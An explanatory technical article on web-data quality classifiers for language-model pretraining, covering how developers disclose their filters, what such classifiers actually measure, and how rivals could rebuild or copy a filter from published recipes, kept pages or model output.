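The classifiers ranked in the same order in Reflection's training runs as in these tests, whereas DataComp-LM had found little connection between the two. Reflection's tests may have been better designed, or its classifiers may have differed enough for any test to detect.

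Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also describes many classifiers. Microsoft AI scores web pages for quality, topic, educational value and educational level. Large language models judge the more ambiguous cases, and people label examples for training the classifiers and checking the models' judgments. The paper's main account of filtering doesn't name these models. Microsoft AI also withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers, partly for "competitive reasons".

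Microsoft AI describes in more detail a later filter, which it uses for the stage after pretraining. The filter selects documents, mostly PDFs, with high technical correctness and at least an intermediate depth of reasoning. They must also reach the "Analyze" level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to rank tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. These criteria come from a taxonomy published by another company, Essential AI, so a rival could reproduce much of the filter without access to Microsoft's systems.

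DeepSeek discloses much less, although it publishes its model weights. The data-construction section of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions a corpus of over 32 trillion tokens and filters to remove mass-produced and templated pages, but no quality classifier or annotator model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the company's data pipeline as "more systematic and standardized" than before. Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes in general terms a system that labels the knowledge in each document and another that grades its difficulty.

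The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from an open Japanese project, gives more detail. It names Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the annotator and describes training a classifier on the labels, starting from a BERT-based embedding model.

### More about the method, less about the annotator

Developers once disclosed very little about their training data. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open dataset from the Allen Institute, found only limited information about Llama 2's data and "next to nothing" about Claude's. Meta's report on Llama 3 was a clear improvement, and Reflection's is more detailed still. But Reflection doesn't name its annotator, whereas Microsoft named its own in 2023 and Meta did so in 2024.

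| | phi-1 (2023) | Llama 3 (2024) | Qwen3 (2025) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator model | GPT-4 | Llama 2 chat model | not named | "a strong LLM" |
| Amount labelled by the annotator | about 100,000 files | not given | not given | several hundred thousand documents |
| Small classifier | random forest | DistilRoberta | not given | in-house, type not given |
| Scoring prompt | main instruction only | not given | not given | not given |
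| Gain from the filter | 5.5 points on HumanEval | not given | not given | 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DataComp-LM's classifier |

The methods are becoming easier to copy from reports, but the exact annotator and prompt are becoming harder to identify. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and most of the companies discussed here publish their weights, which probably makes them more open than average. The companies don't explain why they leave out the annotator's name. Licence terms could be one reason, since the terms on Llama 3's output led NVIDIA to replace a set of labels.

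### When outsiders can't run the annotator

If the annotator is unreleased and the developer doesn't sell access to it, a rival can't reproduce the labels even with the right prompt. But the rival only needs labels that select equally useful pages. NVIDIA's comparison suggests that changing the annotator while keeping the same prompt lowers scores by a point or two at most. Those annotators were all public models of roughly similar ability, however, so the result may not hold for a private annotator that is far more capable.

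Such a lead may not last long, so labels from an unreleased model are most valuable in the months before a public model catches up. A developer has to label its data before it trains the next model, so the annotator is often a generation older than the model it helps to build. Meta used Llama 2 to judge the pages for Llama 3, and anyone could download Llama 3 by the time Meta described this. Whatever model labelled the data for Qwen3 was probably weaker than the finished Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released publicly and the Japanese project then used as annotators.

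Labels from a private model could stay valuable longer for tasks where public models make serious mistakes, such as judging whether a proof in a research paper is correct. Comparing them with the best public model's labels for the same pages would show how much this matters.

A thief who can't run the annotator might gain more from the small set of pages that Reflection used to check its annotator. With the correct answers for those pages, a rival can try different public models and prompts and keep the combination that best matches the answers. The set is also tiny compared with the labels, and an annotator can't replace it, because it records what people at the company consider a good page. A rival could build a similar set, but its staff might disagree with Reflection's about cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects.

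The results of training experiments take much more compute to replace than labels do. To choose its data mix, Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters (those used for each token). Training only 2,000 models of the smallest size would take nearly 500,000 H100 hours, assuming the same 40% efficiency as before and 100 tokens per active parameter, the low end of what Microsoft AI uses for most architecture tests. Labelling FineWeb-Edu's sample probably took a few hundred H100 hours at most.

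Microsoft AI needed even larger models for one of its findings. It compared a mix with extra science and mathematics against one with more code. The science mix did better on science text in small models, but the code mix overtook it when the company trained models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. The company suspects the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science mix and 0.3% of the code mix. By the same estimate, each of these larger runs would take about 1.9 million H100 hours.

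Microsoft AI published the general lesson but didn't name the two sources. Someone who stole only the results for the small models would have chosen the wrong mix. Meta found a similar difference when it added training questions from GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, at the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by 24%, but the 405-billion-parameter model's score barely changed. Records of small experiments can therefore mislead a thief who plans to train a large model. The few results from large runs are worth more because hardly anyone can afford to repeat them.

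## Apple's experiments on what a quality score measures

Stolen classifier weights are worth more if they contain a developer's judgement of what makes a page good for training than if they measure something simpler that a rival could easily reproduce. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) examines what classifiers measure when they are trained to tell a reference set from random pages in the candidate pool. Researchers from Apple and the University of Oxford first released the paper in October 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion* and revised it in June 2026. OpenAI used such a classifier for GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), and DataComp-LM's classifier works the same way.

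### What an ideal classifier calculates

Suppose a classifier learns from equal numbers of reference texts and pool pages. Let *p*HQ be the probability of drawing a given page from the reference set and *p*LQ the probability of drawing it from the pool (the letters stand for high and low quality). If someone hands the classifier a page without saying where it came from, the chance that it came from the reference set is:

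score = *p*HQ / (*p*HQ + *p*LQ)

An ideal classifier would give this score. Dividing the numerator and denominator by *p*LQ gives *r* / (*r* + 1), where *r* = *p*HQ / *p*LQ. The score rises with *r*, so the classifier ranks pages by how many times more likely they are in the reference set than in the pool. Training on unequal numbers of texts from the two sets would change the scores but not the ranking.

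Two invented pages show what this means.

| Page | *p*HQ | *p*LQ | Ratio *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.91 |

Page A is twice as typical of the reference set as page B, but it scores much lower because pages like it are even more common in the pool. If the reference set were Reddit explanations, A might be a chatty reply of a kind common across the web, and B a step-by-step explanation that is rare elsewhere.

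### Better test scores, worse prediction of the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues used RedPajama-V2, a public web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, as the pool. They used the embedding model sBert to turn each page into 384 numbers, then trained a logistic regression to separate the two groups. It multiplies each number by a weight and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The trained part has only 385 numbers and would occupy about 1.5 kB.

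The reference sets ranged from 6.3 million mathematical web pages to 2,250 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. For each set, the team tried a range of thresholds and trained 350-million-parameter models on 8 billion unrepeated tokens from the selected pages.

Stricter thresholds generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, except with the mathematics set, where the strictest selection lowered it. This was probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

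The team also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference set. If filtering worked by finding pages like those in the reference set, these predictions should have improved too. They improved steadily only when ARC-Easy was the reference set. With the others, stricter filtering helped at first and then made the predictions worse. With OpenOrca (3 million instructions with model-written answers) and KnowledgePile (a million documents), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

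The average prediction error, or loss, has two parts:

loss = *H*(reference set) + *KL*(reference set ‖ selected pages)

The first part of the loss is the unpredictability of the reference texts, which filtering can't change. The second part measures how much the selected pages differ from those texts, so a rising loss means the selection has moved away from them. This breakdown is exact only for a model that has learned its training data perfectly, which these small models had not.

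The two invented pages suggest why this happens. A threshold of 0.5 removes every page like A, even though such pages make up more of the reference set than pages like B. A model trained on the remaining pages therefore predicts pages like A badly.

To check this explanation, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss fell on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group. Further training on the top group improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy results, while training on the same amount of text from the whole set did not.

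The team also tried CRISP, a method that samples pages to match the mix of texts in the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on pages selected by CRISP predicted OpenOrca better than those trained on the classifier's selection, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. CRISP did better on ARC-Easy only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

### Filtering twice

Developers often use a filter because they have too little high-quality text to train on. Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether developers would still need a filter if they had enough. They trained a classifier with OpenOrca as the reference set and kept the top 20% of the pool to get a large filtered set. They then trained a second classifier with this large set as the reference and kept the top 1% of the pool. A model trained on the large set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the top 1% under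 the same conditions reached 53.8%.

The large set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't show that web pages can beat an unlimited supply of carefully written text. The experiment also changed both the classifier and the threshold, and the stricter threshold may account for much of the gain.

The formula doesn't fully explain the result either. The large set contains only pages from the top 20%, so each of them is five times as likely to be drawn from that set as from the pool. An ideal second classifier would therefore give them all the same score, 5/6 or 0.83, and could not pick out the best 1%. The real classifier could rank them only because it roughly approximated the ideal one. It probably gave the highest scores to the pages least like the discarded ones.

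### Removing bad pages or finding good ones

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages at scale, not by finding a small set of excellent ones. They also consider the classifier's scores a poor measure of quality in general. They propose that a model trained on a cleaner dataset should be better even at predicting the dirtier text.

Apple's researchers made artificial data by shuffling the tokens of some documents. Models trained on data with fewer shuffled documents were mostly better at predicting data with more of them. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers grouped web pages by their OpenOrca classifier scores. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did.

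A filter can be useful without meeting this demanding definition of quality. Strict selection also appears to do more than remove junk, because accuracy usually kept rising as the threshold tightened instead of leveling off once the worst pages were gone. NVIDIA likewise found that the top 5% of its pages were far more useful than the next few groups. Removing bad pages probably explains much of the gain, and choosing among the rest adds to it, at least on tests of school knowledge.

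### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

The formula applies to classifiers trained with a reference set. A classifier trained on annotation labels, such as FineWeb-Edu's, instead predicts the score an annotator model would give, so it could in principle learn that model's judgement of the content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much such a classifier depends on style.

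In a study released in May 2026, Apple researchers had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep all the facts, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each page.

| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Pages that newly passed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
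| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron labels | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%. Either figure is large for a classifier that kept only 7.5% of the pages in Hugging Face's own test sample. Rewriting every page in Wikipedia style would therefore nearly double the number that pass.

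One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The rewritten version adds a heading and describes how "a user" prepared the tea, but it teaches nothing more than the original. Rewriting raised the page's FineWeb-Edu score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would get it into the dataset. A post inviting readers to reply with haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell slightly to 4.15. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

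Part of the increase is legitimate, because Hugging Face's scoring prompt rewards coherent, well-organised text and the rewriting tidied up messy pages. The study also didn't compare Wikipedia style with other styles, so the classifiers may partly have been responding to the way Qwen writes.

Some of the problem comes from the labels. Three master's students each scored the same 100 documents using Hugging Face's prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. These were the documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. But a thief who trained a better classifier on the stolen labels would still copy Llama's mistakes.

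The weights do make the score depend partly on content. More than 90% of the pages stayed on the same side of the threshold after rewriting, and science pages still scored among the highest. Near the threshold, though, a change of style can determine whether a page passes the filter.

The authors warn that people could exploit this weakness to get harmful pages into training data. Stealing a private classifier's weights would make this easier, because an attacker could score different versions of a page before putting one online.

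### How much depends on subject and format

A quality classifier may have partly learned simple preferences, such as more science and fewer shopping pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the benefit comes from such preferences. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, which gave 576 combinations. They calculated what share of a classifier's selected pages fell into each combination, then drew random pages in the same proportions, so the sample had the classifier's mix of topics and formats but not its choice of individual pages.

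The team trained models of 1 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens of each kind of data.

| Training data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 51.6 |
| Chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix | 53.8 |
| Chosen by the DataComp-LM classifier | 55.1 |
| Random pages in DataComp-LM's mix | 52.8 |

Copying the mix gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of DataComp-LM's. On MMLU alone, the shares were 73% and 56%. Someone who knew FineWeb-Edu's 576 percentages could therefore get most of its benefit without its classifier, by using the topic and format classifiers that Wettig and colleagues released. For a similar private filter, they could work out the percentages from a large enough sample of the finished dataset.

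The classifiers also pick better pages within each topic and format. When the team fixed the mix of topics and formats to one optimised for two of the tests, training on random pages gave a score of 54.6, compared with 56.2 for pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 56.1 for pages chosen by DataComp-LM's. This part of the weights' value is harder to replace with a list of percentages, but these two very different public classifiers both added about 1.5 points.

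### The case for the filters

Filtering reliably produces better models, so a developer may not care what the scores measure. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (October 2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, reported gains in models of three sizes trained on many languages. For 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, a version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average over nine tests to 41.4%, from 38.5% without a quality classifier. The gains were smaller for larger models, partly because the team filtered only the data for the last stage of the larger models' training. At 8 billion parameters, the better of the team's two filters raised the average from 52.9% to 53.4%.

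Some of these gains may come from classifiers favouring text that looks like test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes hiding 35 test questions with their answers among nearly 100,000 web pages. DataComp-LM's classifier ranked every hidden MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%, and FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high. The Gaperon developers' own classifier, trained on labels for general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, did not particularly favour them. Their models lagged further behind competitors on benchmarks than the developers had expected, though the developers list other possible causes.

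A filter with this preference could also let through leaked test questions. The Gaperon developers found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in Olmo 2's training data, which included DataComp-LM's dataset, and 1% in the first Olmo's. Some matches were generic questions that could appear anywhere. Li and colleagues flagged only 0.007% of the documents in DataComp-LM's dataset for containing an MMLU question with one of its answer options, about the same as in other datasets. The 24% is a share of MMLU's questions and the 0.007% is a share of the dataset's documents, so both figures can be right.

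A thief who wants high benchmark scores would benefit from the filter either way, but one who wants a model that writes well or handles everyday conversation would gain less. Hugging Face had already found that FineWeb-Edu weakened models on informal text. Wettig and colleagues found that DataComp-LM's classifier also made models worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising perplexity from 12.1 to 14.0.

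### Using a stolen classifier on another pool

None of these studies is about theft, so what follows is inference. Because *p*LQ is part of the formula, a classifier trained with a reference set contains information about both that set and its owner's pool. Suppose that in a thief's pool, pages like A are rare (0.002) and pages like B are common (0.02). The ideal scores would then be 0.91 for A and 0.33 for B, but the stolen classifier would still score B higher.

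In the Apple study, the pool affected what the classifier learned. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than RedPajama's pages, so the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Choosing OpenOrca texts by length didn't remove this bias. It disappeared only when the team used shorter pages from the pool as the other half of the training examples.

Pools from the same crawls can still be told apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small model to tell whether a text came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It reached about 88% when choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the model's accuracy to 72%, so the datasets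 also differ in their words and content. A quality classifier could learn to treat some of these quirks as signs of a bad page.

The classifiers have transferred well in practice. Sabolčec and colleagues, at EPFL, used a language model to translate about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, which took around 750 H100 hours. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers, then trained small multilingual classifiers to predict those scores from the original pages. Both new classifiers matched the best existing multilingual filter, although neither original classifier had been trained on translated pages. Even a version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier trained only on English pages clearly beat using no filter.

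A stolen classifier therefore probably works almost as well on another pool when both pools consist of ordinary web pages, since much of the junk is similar. The thief would still have to set new thresholds. The EPFL team avoided fixed scores by keeping the top 10% in each language. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on small language models, describes using FineWeb-Edu's classifier on DataComp-LM's dataset with a threshold of 2.75, later raised to 3.2. For PDFs, the thresholds were only 1.75 and 2.1. Hugging Face went further for its own PDF collection and had a newer model, Qwen3-235B, write new labels in each of 69 languages, according to *FinePDFs-Edu*.

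A thief with the reference set could avoid the problem by training a new classifier against random pages from their own pool. For this type of classifier, the reference set is probably worth more than the weights.

A small, high-quality dataset may also be more valuable for training a filter than as training text for a model. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend this use because such sets are too uniform to train a model on. The 2,250 ARC-Easy questions would be a negligible addition to a training run of billions of tokens, but as a reference set they gave the best ARC-Easy results of all the sets tested.

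In the Apple experiments, no reference set was best on every test, but DataComp-LM's public combination of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations did well overall. To be worth stealing, a private set would have to beat that combination on the tasks the thief cares about.

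## Rebuilding a filter without stealing it

Instead of stealing a filter, a rival can repeat a published recipe with new labels, reconstruct a filter from its description or output, or have a competitor's model score pages. The better these substitutes work, the less a thief gains from the original weights and labels.

The best evidence on rebuilding a filter from a published method comes from teams working in languages other than English. Hugging Face published its scoring prompt and method but trained its classifier only on English pages, so these teams collected their own labels.

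### An English classifier on Portuguese pages

For *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) translated Hugging Face's prompt into Portuguese and had GPT-4o score 120,000 web pages. They trained a classifier on 110,000 of them, using embeddings from the Portuguese language model BERTimbau, and tested it on the other 10,000. At a threshold of 3, its F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier on the same pages.

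A score of 0.48 sounds half right, but it probably means that the English classifier rejected nearly everything. Its precision was 0.45 and its recall 0.50, which look like averages over the pages to keep and the pages to discard. Suppose 9.5% of the pages deserve at least a 3, and a classifier rejects them all:

| | Pages to discard | Pages to keep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.905 | 0 | 0.45 |
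| Recall | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.48 |

These averages match the published ones. A lower threshold might have made the filter partly usable, since F1 at a fixed threshold is a poor measure of how well the classifier ranks pages.

A filter can work in a language absent from its training data if its embedding model covers that language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model that covers about 100 languages. They trained a filter on reference texts in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to select French pages. Models with 1 billion parameters had a higher average score when trained on these pages than when trained on pages picked by a French filter. The researchers can't tell whether the filter selected for good content or just for formatting that the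 reference texts share across languages.

### Choosing an annotator

Outsiders who don't know which model wrote a company's labels have to choose a model themselves. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) chose theirs for *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* with a test of 100 texts. A master's student scored 50 Romanian web pages by hand. The other 50 were FineWeb-Edu pages translated into Romanian, which kept the scores from Hugging Face's classifier, so half of the test measured agreement with an existing filter rather than with a person.

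The team tried 12 models with prompts in English and Romanian and compared their errors:

error = √(average of (model's score − reference score)²)

Google's Gemma 3 12B had the lowest error, 0.96 points when prompted in Romanian, followed by Llama 3.3 70B, with 1.00 when prompted in English. The difference means little with only 100 texts, but a small model may be able to score texts about as well as one nearly six times its size. Llama 3 70B, the model behind FineWeb-Edu's labels, had an error of 1.42 when prompted in English, even though half of the reference scores came from a classifier trained on its judgements. It may read Romanian less well than the other two.

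Even the lowest error is large on a scale from 0 to 5. A model that is typically off by a point will put many pages on the wrong side of a threshold.

In *Repetition over Diversity*, the German team of Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) chose Llama 3.3 70B as its annotator over the smaller Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, partly because it averaged 71.1 on five general tests, compared with about 58 for each of the others. Much of the gap comes from one question-answering test that mixes German and English. Without it, the averages are 76.3 for Llama and about 68 for the other two. The five tests measure general ability in German, and none involves scoring web pages. The team also found the smaller models' distributions of page scores inferior.

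The language of the prompt also affects the labels. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) tested Hugging Face's prompt, in English and in Arabic translation, on 10,000 Arabic pages. The annotator, Qwen2.5-72B, followed the English version better and gave lower scores with the Arabic one. Gemma 3 12B, however, did slightly better with a Romanian prompt than with an English one. A thief who stole a prompt without knowing which model it was written for might therefore get noticeably different labels.

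### How many labels a rebuilt classifier needs

AlOtaibi and colleagues labelled 100,000 pages and used them to fine-tune BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model. The resulting classifier had a macro F1 of 0.48, close to the 0.50 they cite for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained on about 450,000 labels. Macro F1 averages the F1 for each of the six scores, so a rare score counts as much as a common one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier almost never gives a 5, which lowers its average.

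The two figures suggest that a rival can get a usable classifier with far fewer labels than Hugging Face collected. They can't show which classifier is better, because they come from different languages, pages, annotators and embedding models. Negoiță and colleagues used over a million labels, more than Hugging Face, and found that agreement with the annotator rose as they added labels.

At the rate estimated earlier for FineWeb-Edu, reading 100,000 pages would take about 13 hours on one H100, and writing the justifications might make that a few times longer. Checking whether the filter helps takes more compute, as each of the Romanian team's three training runs took about 600 GPU hours.

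### What the rebuilt filters did for models

All four teams trained language models on the filtered pages, though their tests differ too much to compare the scores directly.

| Team | Annotator | Pages labelled | Model trained | Result of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlOtaibi and colleagues (Arabic) | Qwen2.5-72B | 100,000 | 1.2 billion parameters, from scratch | average rose from 34.03 to 34.70 |
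| Aynetdinov and colleagues (German) | Llama 3.3 70B | 500,000 | 350 million parameters, from scratch | average rose from 34.35 to 38.62 |
| Almeida and colleagues (Portuguese) | GPT-4o | 120,000 | 1.1 billion parameters, already trained on English | up to about 1.5 points |
| Negoiță and colleagues (Romanian) | Gemma 3 12B | over 1 million | Llama 2 7B, trained further | higher scores on all three tests |

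The German result is the strongest. Aynetdinov and colleagues had Llama score coherence and information value as well as educational value, and trained a classifier for each. Training on pages that passed all three filters raised the average further, to 39.24. These pages made up only 5% of the documents, or 28 billion tokens, so training went through them 3.6 times. A larger, 1-billion-parameter model gained 5.1 points from the same selection. Doubling the amount of unfiltered text raised the smaller model's average by only 0.4 points.

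The Arabic gain of 0.67 points could be due to chance. Three models trained on random samples of the team's final dataset had a standard deviation of 0.35, so the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 0.5. The final dataset also beat the best existing Arabic one by 0.69 points, with three runs for each. Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, but the two datasets differ in more than the classifier. In the same project, replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with a better extraction raised the average by 0.64 points, about as much as the filter did.

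The Portuguese experiment compared 80 billion tokens from an existing dataset with the same tokens plus about 20 billion from pages with high scores for education or for science and technology, so it can't separate the benefit of the filter from that of the extra text. The mixed data also did worse for much of the training, from 60 billion to 150 billion tokens, before pulling ahead. In the Romanian experiment, the filtered pages beat both unfiltered pages and those chosen by JQL, an existing multilingual filter, but the team trained only one model on each dataset.

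Rebuilding can also go wrong. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model on the highest-rated part of a German dataset from the company Aleph Alpha, and it averaged 33.14, below the model trained on random pages. They attribute this to the weaker models that Aleph Alpha used as annotators and classifiers. Document length may also have contributed, since the Aleph Alpha documents averaged only about 300 tokens, compared with 1,150 in the researchers' own best selection.

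Thresholds are no easier to reuse. In *From Data to Device*, another German team (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) had Mistral Small 24B score 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5, and trained a classifier built on the same embedding model as Hugging Face's. Raising the threshold to 2 improved their models, but raising it to 3, Hugging Face's choice, discarded more text without improving them further.

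### What agreement with an annotator doesn't prove

An F1 of 0.77 shows that a small classifier reproduces its annotator's labels fairly well. The annotator may still be wrong about which pages are useful, or score pages differently from the one a rival uses. Negoiță and colleagues used Hugging Face's grading scale, but their filter increased the share of pages about food, whereas FineWeb-Edu's reduces it. The cause could be the annotator, the threshold of 3.5 or a real difference between Romanian and English food pages.

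A classifier's agreement with human ratings can also be misleading. AlOtaibi and colleagues had people rate 100 Arabic pages as good or bad, then tested three fastText classifiers on them. On the half that came from Common Crawl's ready-made text, two of the classifiers labeled 92% and 94% of the pages correctly without finding any good ones, because nearly all the pages were bad. The third had an F1 of 0.91 against the human ratings on a balanced set of 52 pages, but the pages it selected raised the training score by only 0.26 points, less than half the gain from the educational classifier.

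A filter can also rank pages differently from the original and still select useful training data. Turki and colleagues trained a filter on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan. Its ranking of French pages had a correlation of 0.71 with the French filter's, compared with 0.88 for the Nordic filter. Models trained on the pages it selected had the same average rank across the tests as models trained on the French filter's selection, though their accuracy was slightly lower.

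None of these scores measures how close a rebuilt classifier comes to a company's private one, because none of the teams had a private filter to compare with. They knew the prompt and had only to replace the labels. If a company's private prompt is no better than Hugging Face's, these results suggest that its stolen labels are worth little. They are much weaker evidence about a company with a better prompt, which may explain the Beam classifier's lead over the public ones.

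### GPT-3's filter, rebuilt from a description

OpenAI never released the filter it used for GPT-3, but it described the method. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from that description. For the good examples, they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, the book collection Books3, and OpenWebText, an open copy of the web pages OpenAI had gathered through Reddit links. For the other half of the training data, they took 240 million words from a September 2019 web crawl.

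They then trained a logistic regression on words and short word sequences, trying 100 random combinations of settings. On text it had not seen, the classifier told reference texts from crawled pages with an F1 of 90.4% and 91.7% accuracy. Labeling every document as crawled would have been 69% accurate, since there were about 72,000 crawled documents and 33,000 reference texts.

The 90.4% measures how well the copy does the task that OpenAI's filter learned, not how often the two filters agree. Measuring agreement would require OpenAI's scores for a set of pages. The copy probably scores some pages differently, because OpenAI did not identify its book collections and the team had to choose a substitute.

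Even an imperfect copy lets outsiders study which texts a private filter probably scores highly. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. In a sample of opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and each doubling of an article's length added about 9 points. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas also tended to score higher.

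The copy's scores for 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones had nearly the same distribution, so it did not favour accurate reporting. A rival who stole such a filter would be able to detect newspaper-like prose well, but not whether it was accurate.

By 2024, GPT-3's mix of reference texts was not worth stealing. DataComp-LM tested a similar mix, which scored 3.5 points below the combination of instructions and Reddit explanations. Rebuilding the filter was mostly a matter of choosing the right reference texts, which the description had largely disclosed. A description that omitted those texts, as most in recent company reports do, would be much less useful.

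### Copying a filter from the pages it kept

A rival without any description could try to learn a filter from its decisions. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make this easy, because the first contains the pages that the classifier judged and the second those it kept. Suppose Hugging Face had published both without any scores or weights. An outsider could copy the filter in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of FineWeb pages and look up each one in FineWeb-Edu. Record *y* = 1 if it is there and *y* = 0 if it isn't.
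2. Use an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers.
3. Train a classifier to estimate *p*, the chance that the filter kept the page.
4. Test the copy on other pages, and set its threshold so that it keeps the same share as the original.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over the sample:

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For a page the filter kept, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

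A keep-or-drop decision reveals less than a published score, because a kept page shows only that it scored at least 2.5. As a rule of thumb, the number of examples needed is the number of unknowns divided by the acceptable error rate. For 769 unknowns and a 1% error rate, that is about 77,000 pages, a tiny part of FineWeb. For a linear classifier, these decisions would also reveal roughly how it ranks all other pages, because the same weights determine the ranking and the cutoff. A copy of a more complex classifier would be reliable mainly near the threshold.

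When a company's dataset is closed, an outsider can download Common Crawl but can't see which pages the company kept, and so has no labels to train a copy of the filter on. The finished dataset would help, but a page may be missing from it because the language check, a hand-written rule or duplicate removal discarded it. A copy trained on all the missing pages would therefore approximate the whole pipeline. To copy only the quality filter, a thief would also need the pages that filter rejected.

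The thief could instead use the finished dataset as examples of good pages and train a classifier to tell them from random web pages. Mansour and Heckel point out that the DataComp-LM team's extractor often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes pages from that dataset easy to recognise. A classifier could pick out the "good" pages by their blank lines and learn nothing about quality. To prevent this, the thief would have to find the dataset's pages in Common Crawl and extract the text of both groups with the same program.

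### Recognising a dataset from a model's output

Companies that keep their data secret still let people use their models, and a model's output carries traces of its training data. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier that distinguished pages from RefinedWeb, DataComp-LM's dataset and FineWeb-Edu with 89.8% accuracy. They then used three models, each trained on one of these datasets, to generate 8,192 texts, starting every text from a single token. The same classifier matched 89.2% of these texts to the right dataset, nearly equal to its accuracy on the original pages.

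Much of what identifies a dataset comes from the pipeline code rather than the choice of pages. When GPT-4o mini rewrote pages from C4 and FineWeb sentence by sentence, keeping the format, a classifier could still identify which dataset a page came from 83.2% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the originals. Accuracy fell to 66.0% when GPT-4o mini was told to avoid line breaks and lists. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 63.5%, so the datasets also differ in vocabulary.

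The method can also estimate how much of each source went into a model. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two 1.3-billion-parameter models whose data mix was public. They generated 2,048 texts from each model and counted how many resembled each source. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources, such as books, code and Wikipedia. The main confusion was between Common Crawl and C4, which is made from Common Crawl.

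Knowing a company's rough mix of sources is useful to a rival, but it doesn't give them a copy of the filter. The classifier can recognise only datasets it was trained on, and those don't include a private dataset. Products such as ChatGPT are also harder to sample, because a chat model given a single token tends to reply with a greeting instead of text like its training data. A rival with access to a raw model could use its output as a reference set, but a filter trained that way might mostly learn to detect machine-written text.

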